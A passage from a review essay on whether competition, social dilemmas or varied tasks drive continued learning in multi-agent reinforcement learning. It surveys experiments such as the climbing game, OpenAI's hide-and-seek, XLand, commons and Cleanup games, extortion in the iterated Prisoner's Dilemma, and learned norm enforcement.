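Programs that train only against their latest copies can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against all their past copies avoids this but leads towards equilibrium, where the learner can no longer gain by changing its strategy. The theorem that makes zero-sum self-play reliable therefore also implies that its curriculum ends.

Advocates of competition can answer that learning in a rich game continues for a very long time. Leibo and colleagues expect competitive learning to approach equilibrium when a game has few strategies, but they observe that self-play in Go and chess seems able to keep producing innovations. The size of the game is therefore an essential part of the explanation, since competition gives both players a reason to keep improving but they can do so only while there are strategies left to discover.

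Self-play also misses some weaknesses, because it reveals only those that the copies happen to exploit. A different kind of search can find more. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) tested TiZero, a strong team of football video game agents trained through self-play. The search varied the starting position and kept the situations in which TiZero fell furthest behind other known policies. It found a diverse set of failures, including one that involved the offside rule.

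### The climbing game

Cooperative learning can stop much earlier than competitive learning. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, and in a finite game that score has a maximum. If players change strategies one at a time, and only when the score rises, they can never return to an earlier combination of strategies. They therefore cannot cycle as they might in rock-paper-scissors, but they must eventually stop, possibly far below the maximum.

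Claus and Boutilier demonstrate this with the climbing game, in which two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff, which depends on both choices.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but two beginners can't know that. Against a partner who acts at random, action 1 earns the row player an average of −6.3, action 2 earns −5.7, and action 3 earns 1.7. For the column player, the averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both players soon prefer action 3, and each receives 5.

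The row player then discovers that action 2 pays 6 while the column player stays with action 3. The column player can then raise the payoff to 7 by also choosing action 2. Now neither player can improve the result alone. If either switched to action 1, the payoff would fall to −30. A switch to action 3 would lower it to 0 if the row player made it, or to 6 if the column player did.

The learners in the experiment used Q-learning, a method in which each player keeps a running estimate of what its actions are worth. They usually chose the action with the highest estimate and explored less as time went on. Over about 2,500 rounds, they followed the path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed at 7.

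To escape, both players would have to change actions together. Suppose the partner chooses only between actions 1 and 2. Action 1 is then the row player's best choice only if the partner picks it more than 73 percent of the time, and for the column player the threshold is 77 percent. Exploration is unlikely to get them past these thresholds. If each player tries a different action in one round out of ten, picking evenly between the other two, they will both try action 1 in the same round once in 400 rounds on average. Over those 400 rounds, one of them will try it alone about 36 times, and both players will lose 30 each time.

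Claus and Boutilier also show that, in common-payoff games generally, the probability that play reaches an equilibrium approaches 1 if the players keep sampling all their actions, reduce their learning rate at a suitable pace, and gradually stop exploring. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach, and their chance of leaving a poor one declines as they explore less.

The two steps from 5 to 7 form an autocurriculum, because the row player's change alters the column player's best action. But the sequence is short, and neither step requires a new skill.

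Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable for a similar reason. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who starts cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0, so both would have to change together to reach 3 each. The dilemma is worse than the climbing game in one respect, because even after both players cooperate, each could gain by defecting again. Two players who reached 11 in the climbing game would have no reason to switch.

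These games support a narrower conclusion than advocates of competition sometimes draw: learners can settle below the maximum score and then receive no signal that anything better exists. This is a more serious problem than the existence of a maximum, which doesn't by itself make a curriculum short. A cooperative task can be enormously difficult, and competitive games like Go are finite too. Changing how learners explore can help them avoid settling too low. In a related game with a heavy penalty for miscoordination, Claus and Boutilier made players favour actions that could score well if the partner cooperated, while taking account of how likely the partner was to do so. These players reached the best outcome every time, but their optimism came from the designers rather than from anything the partner did.

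### Hide-and-seek

The clearest demonstration of the competition account was the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to wait through the first 40 percent of each game while the hiders prepared. After that, every hider received 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

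| Phase | New strategy | Approximate games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
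| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. The fifth relied on a quirk of the simulation that let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it had grabbed. With the default settings, training needed 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames to reach the fourth phase. The neural network had only 1.6 million parameters, but each update used a very large batch of experience. Training never converged when the batches were a quarter of the default size or smaller.

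The experimenters also trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved the boxes around a good deal when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also counted features such as rotation and speed. Someone therefore had to decide in advance which kinds of novelty were interesting, whereas competition between teams made useful skills worth learning without that guidance.

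Cooperation developed inside the teams. Hiders often brought separate boxes to the same building site. While preparing against box riding, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, two of them pushed the waiting seekers into a corner and a third followed with a box to wall the seekers in. This fits the 2019 manifesto's expectation that rivalry between groups aligns the interests of their members. The members faced no social dilemma, though, because each team shared a single reward.

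The six phases also appeared when each side had only one player, so rivalry could produce them without teamwork. But rivalry was not sufficient in every setting. When the experimenters removed the walls, games with teams of varying size went through four phases, and one-against-one games went through only two. The players still had opposed interests, but they had less to learn in a less varied world.

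The skills also accumulated unevenly. Baker and colleagues further trained agents from each phase on separate tests. In a test that required an agent to lock a box and return to its starting place, performance rose with every phase, and agents from the sixth did 20 percent better than those from the first. But the ability to keep count of hidden boxes was strongest in the first phase and later declined. On building tasks, agents from the first phase did about as well as later ones, although they had not yet learned to use tools. The researchers described the range of strategies as bounded and thought a seventh phase unlikely without changes to the environment.

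### Let the tasks change instead

The importance of the walls lends some support to the case for varied tasks. If a varied world gives rivals something to learn, perhaps it can do the same for agents whatever their payoffs. For any one agent, an opponent, a teammate and a wall are all parts of the situation it has to deal with.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind system built on this idea. In XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, a task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals consist of simple relations joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might score while holding a purple sphere near a yellow one. Each player sees only its own goal. About 200 basic relations can generate more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

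The games range from full competition to full cooperation, and Stooke and colleagues measure where each one falls. They list every combination of true and false relations and keep those in which at least one player scores. The game's cooperativeness is the fraction of these in which all players score. If one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to stand near a yellow pyramid, at least one scores in three of the four combinations and both score in one, so the game's cooperativeness is 1/3. Hide-and-seek has a cooperativeness of 0, and a game in which both players have the same goal has a cooperativeness of 1.

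Training combined three processes. Reinforcement learning improved each agent on its current tasks. A generator changed those tasks in response to the agents' performance to keep them usefully challenging. From time to time, a new generation of agents started by imitating the previous generation, whose members then joined the pool of possible opponents and partners.

The resulting agent earned some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that the researchers had kept out of training. Earning some reward is a low bar, however, because an agent could do so by satisfying its goal for a moment in a two-minute game. Stooke and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a fixed range of tasks did not succeed, and that adapting the tasks was particularly important compared with drawing them at random. They also saw cooperation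 between agents increase during training.

XLand shows that a task generator can sustain learning across a mixture of games, but it does not show that payoffs are irrelevant. Many of the games were competitive, and new generations of agents kept changing the pool of players. Either could have contributed to the escalation. To separate the causes, one could run the same generator only on fully cooperative games with a fixed set of partners.

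The method also limits the challenges an agent can meet, because the generator builds its games from shapes, colours and relations that people chose. People no longer have to invent individual tasks, but they still have to design the space of tasks, which is a milder version of the problem problem.

### A coach for a cooperative team

A recent experiment by Pantè and colleagues comes closer to testing cooperation by itself. They trained a team of StarCraft agents that all shared one reward, with a system that uses videos of the team to pick its next task. The game's built-in program, which does not learn, controlled the enemy troops. No opponent was adapting to exploit the team, so any increase in difficulty had to come from the choice of tasks.

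Each task consisted of a map, which fixed the troops on both sides, and a difficulty setting for the enemy. The agents practised on 16 tasks in a row, for 10 million steps each. After each task, a vision-language model (a program that takes in video and text and outputs text) received a recording of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It then recommended what to practise next. The experimenters kept three maps out of these curricula and trained every team for another 10 million steps on each before measuring the team's win rate.

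| New map | No curriculum | Random tasks | Model given text only | Model given video and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 40% | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 4% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 16% | 59% | 21% | 76% |

On the two maps with Stalkers and Zealots, two kinds of troops, the video made a large difference. The researchers suggest this is because a team that loses every battle may still be close to a winning strategy, and a recording can reveal this even when the win rate is zero. On the marine map the curricula performed about equally well. Each figure is an average of five runs, some of which varied widely.

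Random tasks are the fairest comparison, because the team without a curriculum had much less practice overall. The random tasks were also varied, yet they didn't help the three Stalkers. Two standard methods that choose tasks by a numerical score did even worse, winning no more than 4 percent of battles on any of the three maps. The teams therefore needed suitable tasks in a suitable order, not just varied ones.

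Careful tuning can work as well as a good curriculum. Agents trained directly on each new map, using the best settings from an earlier search, did better than the video-guided team on two of the three maps. The search took about 17 billion steps for each map, roughly a hundred times as many as the whole curriculum. The curriculum therefore saved a lot of training, but it did not take the team beyond what direct training could reach.

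The study shows that a cooperative team can keep improving without an adaptive rival, at least over 16 tasks from a finite list. None of the comparisons used an adaptive rival, so the study doesn't establish whether the team would have learned more from one. Other researchers have applied the same idea to cooperation with unfamiliar partners by training agents across many cooperative environments.

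Competition and varied tasks can also work together. Samvelyan's MAESTRO, a method for two-player zero-sum games, keeps a population of opponents and a collection of environments for each one. It chooses an opponent and an environment together, looking for pairs in which the learner falls furthest short of what it could achieve. As training went on, the arenas in a laser tag game gained more walls, and the tracks in a racing game gained more sharp turns. Because the opponents and the environment generator both adapt, it is hard to credit either alone.

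### Predictions on the four tests

The view that internal dilemmas drive learning, the competition view and the varied-tasks view disagree about what the four tests should find.

| Test | Internal dilemmas | Competition | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other agents' adaptations create the challenge? | Yes, including those of the agent's own group | Yes, mainly those of rivals | Not necessarily: new tasks keep coming even if the other agents stop learning |
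| Does it need new skills? | Yes, when one solution creates a different kind of dilemma | Yes, as long as rivals can find new weaknesses | Yes, if the generator keeps raising the difficulty |
| Do skills accumulate? | Yes, if the group preserves its institutions | Yes, if learners keep facing old strategies as well as new ones | Yes, if training returns to earlier tasks |
| Do they work outside the training population? | With newcomers, if the group has learned to bring them into its institutions | Against new opponents in two-player zero-sum games, with no assurance for teammates | With partners and tasks similar to those the generator produced |

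The views differ most over a group of agents that faces a social dilemma in an unchanging world, with no outside rival. If internal dilemmas are enough, the agents should keep learning new skills after they have learned to cooperate, because maintaining cooperation will create new problems. If the competition view is right, learning should slow once the agents stop trying to exploit one another, and resume if a rival group arrives. If the varied-tasks view is right, learning should slow as soon as the agents have mastered that world, whether or not they cooperate, and a change of world should restart it even without a rival.

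## Whether agents keep learning once they cooperate

Since 2017, researchers have often trained agents in the situation that best separates the three views, a social dilemma in an unchanging world with no outside rival. Usually, two to twelve agents share a small map. Most of these experiments test whether the agents come to cooperate, and few continue for long after that. The training records still give some evidence of what the agents learned, in what order, and where the sequence stopped.

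### Gathering and Wolfpack over time

In Gathering, two players compete for apples and can shoot each other. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a shot player stayed out of the game, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting. Agents shot often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and rarely when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of shooting changed later, it almost always rose.

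Agents that gave more weight to future rewards shot more often. Leibo and colleagues think this is because the benefit of a hit comes only later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these patient agents didn't learn to shoot. A larger store of past experience reduced shooting, apparently because it improved agents' dodging more than their aim.

The wolves in Wolfpack learned two ways to cooperate. Some found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before catching it. Neither method led to a further stage.

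### A commons that collapses and recovers

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, observed a longer sequence. In their game, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 1 percent chance of refilling if one or two apples are nearby, 5 percent if three or four are, and 10 percent if more are. A patch with no apples left stays bare until the game restarts.

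Agents can also fire a beam that removes another player for 25 steps. The only drawback of firing is the time spent chasing and aiming. An agent that trained alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal, sustainable way to harvest. Groups went through three phases.

| Phase | Approximate training episodes | Behaviour | State of the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | 0 to 900 | Agents wander at random, then learn to head for dense patches and stop using the beam | Plentiful throughout each game |
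| Tragedy | 900 to 1,500 | Agents harvest as fast as they can | Gone about halfway through the game |
| Maturity | From 1,500 | Agents remove one another, at first only when apples are scarce and later in times of plenty too | The stock lasts for the whole game |

At the worst point, agents collected less than half as many apples per game as they had when they moved at random. In the last phase, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level. The recovery came from agents frequently removing one another with the beam rather than from learned restraint. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the groups harvested much less sustainably.

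Each phase created the conditions for the next. Better harvesting made apples scarce, and scarcity made it worthwhile to learn to aim the beam. In a separate experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map.

Walls made it easier for agents to exclude others from a region. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one was richer. On maps with extra entrances or no inner walls, being the first to learn this brought no lasting advantage.

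Perolat and colleagues also compared the returns from using and not using the beam. Late in training, an agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did, so self-interested agents would all use it. The average return would have been highest if seven agents had not used it. The group settled into a pattern of conflict in which no agent could raise its own return by changing its behavior alone. The researchers describe no fourth phase.

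### What the designers had to add

Cooperation appeared in later experiments after researchers changed the agents' rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, which starts each game too dirty for any apples to grow. A player has to leave the field to clean it, which earns no direct reward. Harvest resembles the commons game, with apples that grow back faster when more of them remain nearby. In both games, a player can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another player's by 50.

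Standard reinforcement learning agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues then added a dislike of unequal rewards, following a model from behavioural economics. At each step, agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players j. The quantity e is a running total of a player's recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The weight α works like envy, because it penalises an agent for falling behind. The weight β works like guilt, because it penalises an agent for being ahead.

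The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values and five players, an agent that is level with all but one player loses 5 at a step where it is 4 points behind that player, but only 0.05 where it is 4 points ahead.

| Added motive | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Groups of five guilty agents cooperate, with two of them doing much of the cleaning | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
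| Envy | No greater cooperation | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

Guilt works well in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. Fines don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, an envious agent has reason to fine others at the moment they take too much. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. The added motives helped agents connect an action with a consequence that would otherwise have come much later.

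Both solutions had weaknesses. Fines used up a large part of what the group earned in Harvest. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to share the trait. The single envious agent in Harvest enforced cooperation without second-order free-riding because its reward gave it a private reason to punish, but the designers had built that reason in.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used simulated evolution to set the agents' motives instead. They kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game. Each agent learned from its game reward plus an extra reward, which a very small neural network computed from the recent or expected rewards of all five players. Selection adjusted this network over many games, while reinforcement learning trained the agents' policies during each game.

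| How players met | Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | Total reward of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| At random | A separate network for each agent, selected for that agent's own success | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| With others of similar cooperativeness | None | No better in either game |
| With others of similar cooperativeness | A separate network for each agent | Very high in both games |
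| At random | One network shared by all five players, selected for the group's total | About as high in both games |

A group scores 400 in Harvest when everyone collects apples as quickly as possible. Evolution still required design, because Wang and colleagues had to match cooperators with one another or select reward networks by the success of the whole group. They also gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards. In Cleanup, selection produced a fairly simple motive, in which an agent benefits when others do. Harvest appeared to need a more complex one, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too much.

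These additions made cooperation rewarding but gave agents little reason to develop further skills once they cooperated. In Cleanup, for example, a group with enough cleaners and guilty apple collectors has solved its problem. If a selfish newcomer exploited them, they would need a new defence, but their fixed sense of guilt would give them little incentive to develop one.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

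In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without adding any social motive. Their work builds on earlier research into shaping, in which one player influences what its partner learns, for example by rewarding the partner's cooperation now so that it cooperates more often later.

Earlier methods built shaping into the agents. Some calculated how an agent's behaviour would alter its partner's next learning update, which required assumptions about how the partner learned. Others divided the agents into those that updated often and slower ones that learned from the effects of many such updates. Weis and colleagues asked whether ordinary self-interested agents would learn to shape each other if their partners were varied enough.

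Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds with the following payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each learning agent plays half its games with another learner and half with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experimenters draw each probability at random between 0 and 1. Some of these partners cooperate whatever happens, some respond to good treatment, and many behave erratically. The learner doesn't know which kind of partner it has and must infer it from the moves.

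The experimenters used two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, is a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement, or PPI, is a new method that uses a neural network to predict the next move, observation and reward from the history of the game. The network first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Before each move, PPI simulates 15 further rounds to estimate the value Q of each action, then multiplies the network's probability for that action by exp(0.01 × Q) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the estimated value of cooperating is 10 points higher than that of defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by about 11 percent. The network then retrains on 20,000 new games together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats for 30 phases.

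Both methods led to cooperation between learners, in results averaged over 10 runs. Two changes to the training each produced mutual defection instead:

- Learners met only other learners. Without varied partners, they had no need to learn how to adapt during a game. For PPI, the experimenters also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so this comparison changed more than the choice of partners.
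- The experimenters told learners whom they were facing. A learner received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a signal that its partner was another learner. It could then choose a suitable policy from the start and, again, didn't need to adapt during the game.

The second comparison kept the same pool of partners, so it shows that variety alone was not enough. The learners also had to discover what kind of partner they had while playing.

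### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. The agent learned to adjust within a single game, moving towards the best reply to whichever strategy it met. It did this by using the history of the game to choose its moves, without any change to its network's weights.

An agent that cooperates more whenever doing so increases its reward is vulnerable to extortion. Its partner can adopt a strategy that makes the agent's cooperation raise the agent's own reward a little and the partner's much more. Weis and colleagues take this idea from 2012 work by William Press and Freeman Dyson.

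The following strategy is an example for the payoffs above. The extorter cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round.

| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Extorter cooperated, partner defected | 30% |
| Extorter defected, partner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Over a long game, the extorter earns three times as much as its partner.

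| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average per round | Extorter's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| At random, half the time | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Always | 0.43 | 1.29 |

A partner that tries to raise its own score against an extorter will cooperate more, but the extorter gains more from this than the partner does. The extorter earns more than the 1 per round it would get from mutual cooperation.

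To see whether an agent would learn something similar, the experimenters froze the adaptable agent from the first step and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the rewards. The extorter earned about 0.9 with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. The PPI extorter earned slightly less than it would have from mutual cooperation, but more than from mutual defection.

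Extortion stops working when both players attempt it. If two players used the example strategy, each would have to earn three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn 0, so they would end up defecting. Either could then raise its average to 0.43 by always cooperating, so both would have a reason to yield. The trained agents are less rigid, but they responded to a similar pressure. When Weis and colleagues paired two PPI extorters and let them continue learning, each drew more cooperation from the other within a game. Training then reinforced this change, and they moved towards mutual cooperation.

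The same pattern appeared during training in the full pool. Before they settled on cooperation, learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. Against fixed strategies that did not reward cooperation, they mostly defected.

### Whether the sequence continues

The agents first learn to adapt to a partner, then to exploit partners that adapt, and then to cooperate with partners that try to exploit them. This is a short autocurriculum with some escalation, since extorting an adaptable partner takes more than finding the best reply to a fixed one. It ends with cooperation in the published runs, and Weis and colleagues report no later stage in which the learners find new ways to exploit cooperators or to defend against exploitation.

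A2C extorters paired outside the mixed pool first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The fixed strategies in the full pool may also help to preserve cooperation, because learners that still meet them have to keep the ability to adapt, and extorters paired without them don't get that practice.

Experimenters could test whether agents are progressing or only cycling between cooperation and defection by freezing them at several points in training and training a new extorter against each frozen copy. If later copies were harder to extort, the agents would be improving even though they already cooperated. Changes in their behaviour would be little evidence of progress if all the copies were equally easy to extort.

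The length of the game creates another possible challenge. A player who defects in the last round gains 1 against a cooperator and can't suffer for it later. If both players expect this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks treat a game of that length much like an endless one. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds, a new skill that could undo cooperation instead of building on it.

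The experiment is also much simpler than Cleanup or Harvest. Cooperation is a single move, and agents never have to learn how to clean a river or guard a territory. Running the mixed pool in one of those games could show whether mutual extortion still leads to cooperation when extortion and cooperation both take skill, and whether the agents then find further ways to improve.

### Automated research on the same games

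*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) instead uses language models to search for cooperative methods, at two levels. At the lower level, a language model writes a Python program that controls all the players, then revises it based on how well it performs. At the upper level, the coding agent Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites the instructions, feedback and helper code that the lower model receives, and keeps a change only if the resulting program scores better on test games.

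The experiment used versions of Cleanup with ten players, where cleaning reduces a player's reward by 1, and Gathering with four. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs in separate runs. In some Cleanup runs the researcher agent had to maximise the group's total reward per step, and in others the total reward of the worst-off player. The table gives the average results for Cleanup. Equality is close to 1 when all players earn about the same.

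| Goal | Program writer | Group reward per step | Equality | Worst-off player's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hand-designed setup | Gemini | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Original, hand-designed setup | Sonnet | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Group reward | Gemini | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Group reward | Sonnet | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Worst-off player | Gemini | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Worst-off player | Sonnet | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

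A game lasts 1,000 steps, so a group reward of 3.20 per step averages 320 per player. Yet the worst-off player lost 211, because the programs assigned some players to clean permanently. In all four runs where the goal was to help the worst-off player, the researcher agent added a way to share the work. In three, players took turns cleaning, and in the fourth, they all switched together between cleaning and collecting, depending on how dirty the river was. None of the four runs where the goal was to maximise group reward included such a mechanism. With Gemini, sharing the work reduced the group's total reward by only about 1 percent.

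These methods are more elaborate than anything the guilty or envious agents learned, but they did not come from players adapting to one another. Gallego points out that one program controls everyone, which turns the dilemma into a problem of coordination and scheduling. A player can't skip its turn cleaning the river for its own benefit. If each player had its own program and its own interests, the group would also need a way to make sure everyone took their turn, and that could create the second-order dilemma described earlier.

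The search also levelled off. In Gathering, all four runs reached a group reward of about 2.5 within two to four rounds of changes. In Cleanup, the runs that maximised group reward ended between about 3.1 and 3.25, despite very different starting scores. Across all 12 runs, the researcher agent kept 47 changes and discarded 46 that did not improve the score. Some of the discarded changes gave the program writer too many hints or too much feedback, and others had it revise a working program until it got worse. A better search might raise these scores, but each game has a limited supply of apples, and no adapting opponent makes the task harder as the programs improve.

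### What the four tests find

The table below applies the four tests to the main experiments.

| Experiment | Do other agents' adaptations create the challenge? | Does it need new skills? | Do skills accumulate? | Do they work outside the training population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons game | Yes, as better harvesting causes scarcity and conflict | Yes, including aiming and guarding territory | Partly, as agents add the use of the beam to harvesting | Untested |
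| Cleanup and Harvest with added motives | Partly, but designers or selection supply the motive to cooperate | Yes, including cleaning and well-timed fines | No sign of a further stage | Doubtful for guilty agents, which others can exploit |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a mixed pool | Partly, as fixed strategies start the process and other learners continue it | Yes, including identifying and extorting a partner | Yes, up to cooperation, though some pairs trained outside the pool later defect | Yes for new fixed strategies of the same kind, untested for learners from other runs |
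| Automated research | No, as a researcher agent changes the setup | Yes, including sharing work and dividing territory | Yes, because the search keeps only improvements | Untested with players that run other programs |

The commons game and the mixed pool come closest to escalation driven by the agents themselves. In both, agents develop new skills through conflict over who gets the larger share, as the competition view predicts. Neither experiment needed an outside rival, which gives some support to the idea that a group can generate its own challenges. But the view that internal dilemmas drive learning makes a stronger prediction, that solving one dilemma will create another, and neither experiment shows this. The commons agents never learn to share without conflict, and the mixed-pool learners stop developing new strategies once they cooperate.

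The mixed pool also supports part of the case for variety. The fixed strategies don't learn, but without them the learners never acquire the ability that leads to extortion and then cooperation. The learners also fail to acquire it when they are told who their partners are, so varied partners seem to help only if an agent has to find out how to treat each one.

These results are weaker evidence that learning stops than they might appear. Perolat and colleagues found that agents can keep becoming more competent while their rewards stay the same or fall. In their study, rewards fell when agents got better at harvesting and emptied the commons. Agents that cooperate could therefore still be learning even if their rewards stay level, for example by getting better at detecting cheats that rarely succeed. Testing them against frozen earlier versions and newly trained exploiters would reveal such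 progress.

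## Whether agents build norms and institutions

The agents in those experiments could fine one another or clean a river, but they had no way to adopt a rule. The view that internal dilemmas drive learning depends on groups making their own rules.

Agents can obey a rule that the designers supplied, to avoid the penalty for breaking it. They can also enforce a rule by learning to recognise and punish violations, or originate a rule that nobody gave them. Only a group that originates rules could keep producing new institutions, but groups that obey or enforce existing rules can look just as orderly to an observer. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the designers supplied.

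### A pointless taboo

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies enforcement in a foraging game. Eight agents at a time share a small map with berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each further berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many others, so it can hardly tell which one was poisonous.

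Agents can also fire a beam that takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In some conditions, the simulation changes the colour of any agent that eats a forbidden berry. The other agents can see this mark, but the offender can't. Hitting a marked agent earns the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and clears the mark.

| Condition | Forbidden berries |
|---|---|
| No rule | None |
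| Useful rule | The poisonous colour |
| Useful rule and pointless rule | The poisonous colour and one harmless colour |

Populations never learned to avoid the poison without a rule. When there was a rule, agents learned skills in a fixed order. They first stopped shooting at unmarked neighbours, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Breaking a taboo carries no risk of punishment until somebody can enforce it, so the shooters' progress created a new problem for the eaters.

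Populations with the pointless taboo broke the rules more often at first because they had two rules to break. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than populations with a single taboo, and they avoided the poison more reliably. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Both berries produce the same mark, so an agent that learns to punish those who break the pointless rule can also enforce the useful one. Better enforcement then gives everyone a stronger reason to avoid both berries. The skill also seemed to last longer, since some populations with one taboo relapsed into shooting unmarked agents and none with two taboos did.

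The pointless rule has a drawback, because every correct punishment reduces the group's total score by 20 points and every mistaken one reduces it by 55. Groups with this extra taboo earned more than groups without it only in the middle of training. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) is the later journal version of this work.

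*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) introduces the idea of a "silly rule" and gives another reason to keep such rules. Each time members see a rule enforced, they learn how willing the group is to punish. In simulations, groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden were less likely to collapse after members mistakenly came to believe that the group had too few punishers.

These results partly answer the objection that learners would get too little practice at the upper levels of punishment, since minor rules could provide that practice. But the berry game has no upper levels. Its designers wrote the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for hitting them, so no agent had a reason to leave enforcement to others.

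### Learning what to punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents settle what was forbidden. Each agent has a neural network classifier that predicts from another agent's recent behaviour whether the group would punish it. The classifier learns from a public record of every time one agent had another within range of its beam, with firing counted as disapproval and not firing as approval.

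The agents also have a built-in incentive to punish as the group does. An agent that fires receives an extra reward α if its classifier estimates at least a 50 percent chance of disapproval, and loses β otherwise. An agent that does not fire gets neither the reward nor the penalty. In the main experiments, the penalty β was twice the reward α.

In one of their two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes free-riders easy to spot. A first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. If a second hit follows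 soon afterwards, the agent is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

On average over 20 runs, groups with classifiers filled more than half the field with a single colour, and they earned more than groups of ordinary agents even with the penalties deducted. They didn't fire more often, so the gain came from which agents they hit. In the second game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, groups had to choose one kind to clean, because cleaning both equally produced no apples. Groups with classifiers again coordinated better and earned more.

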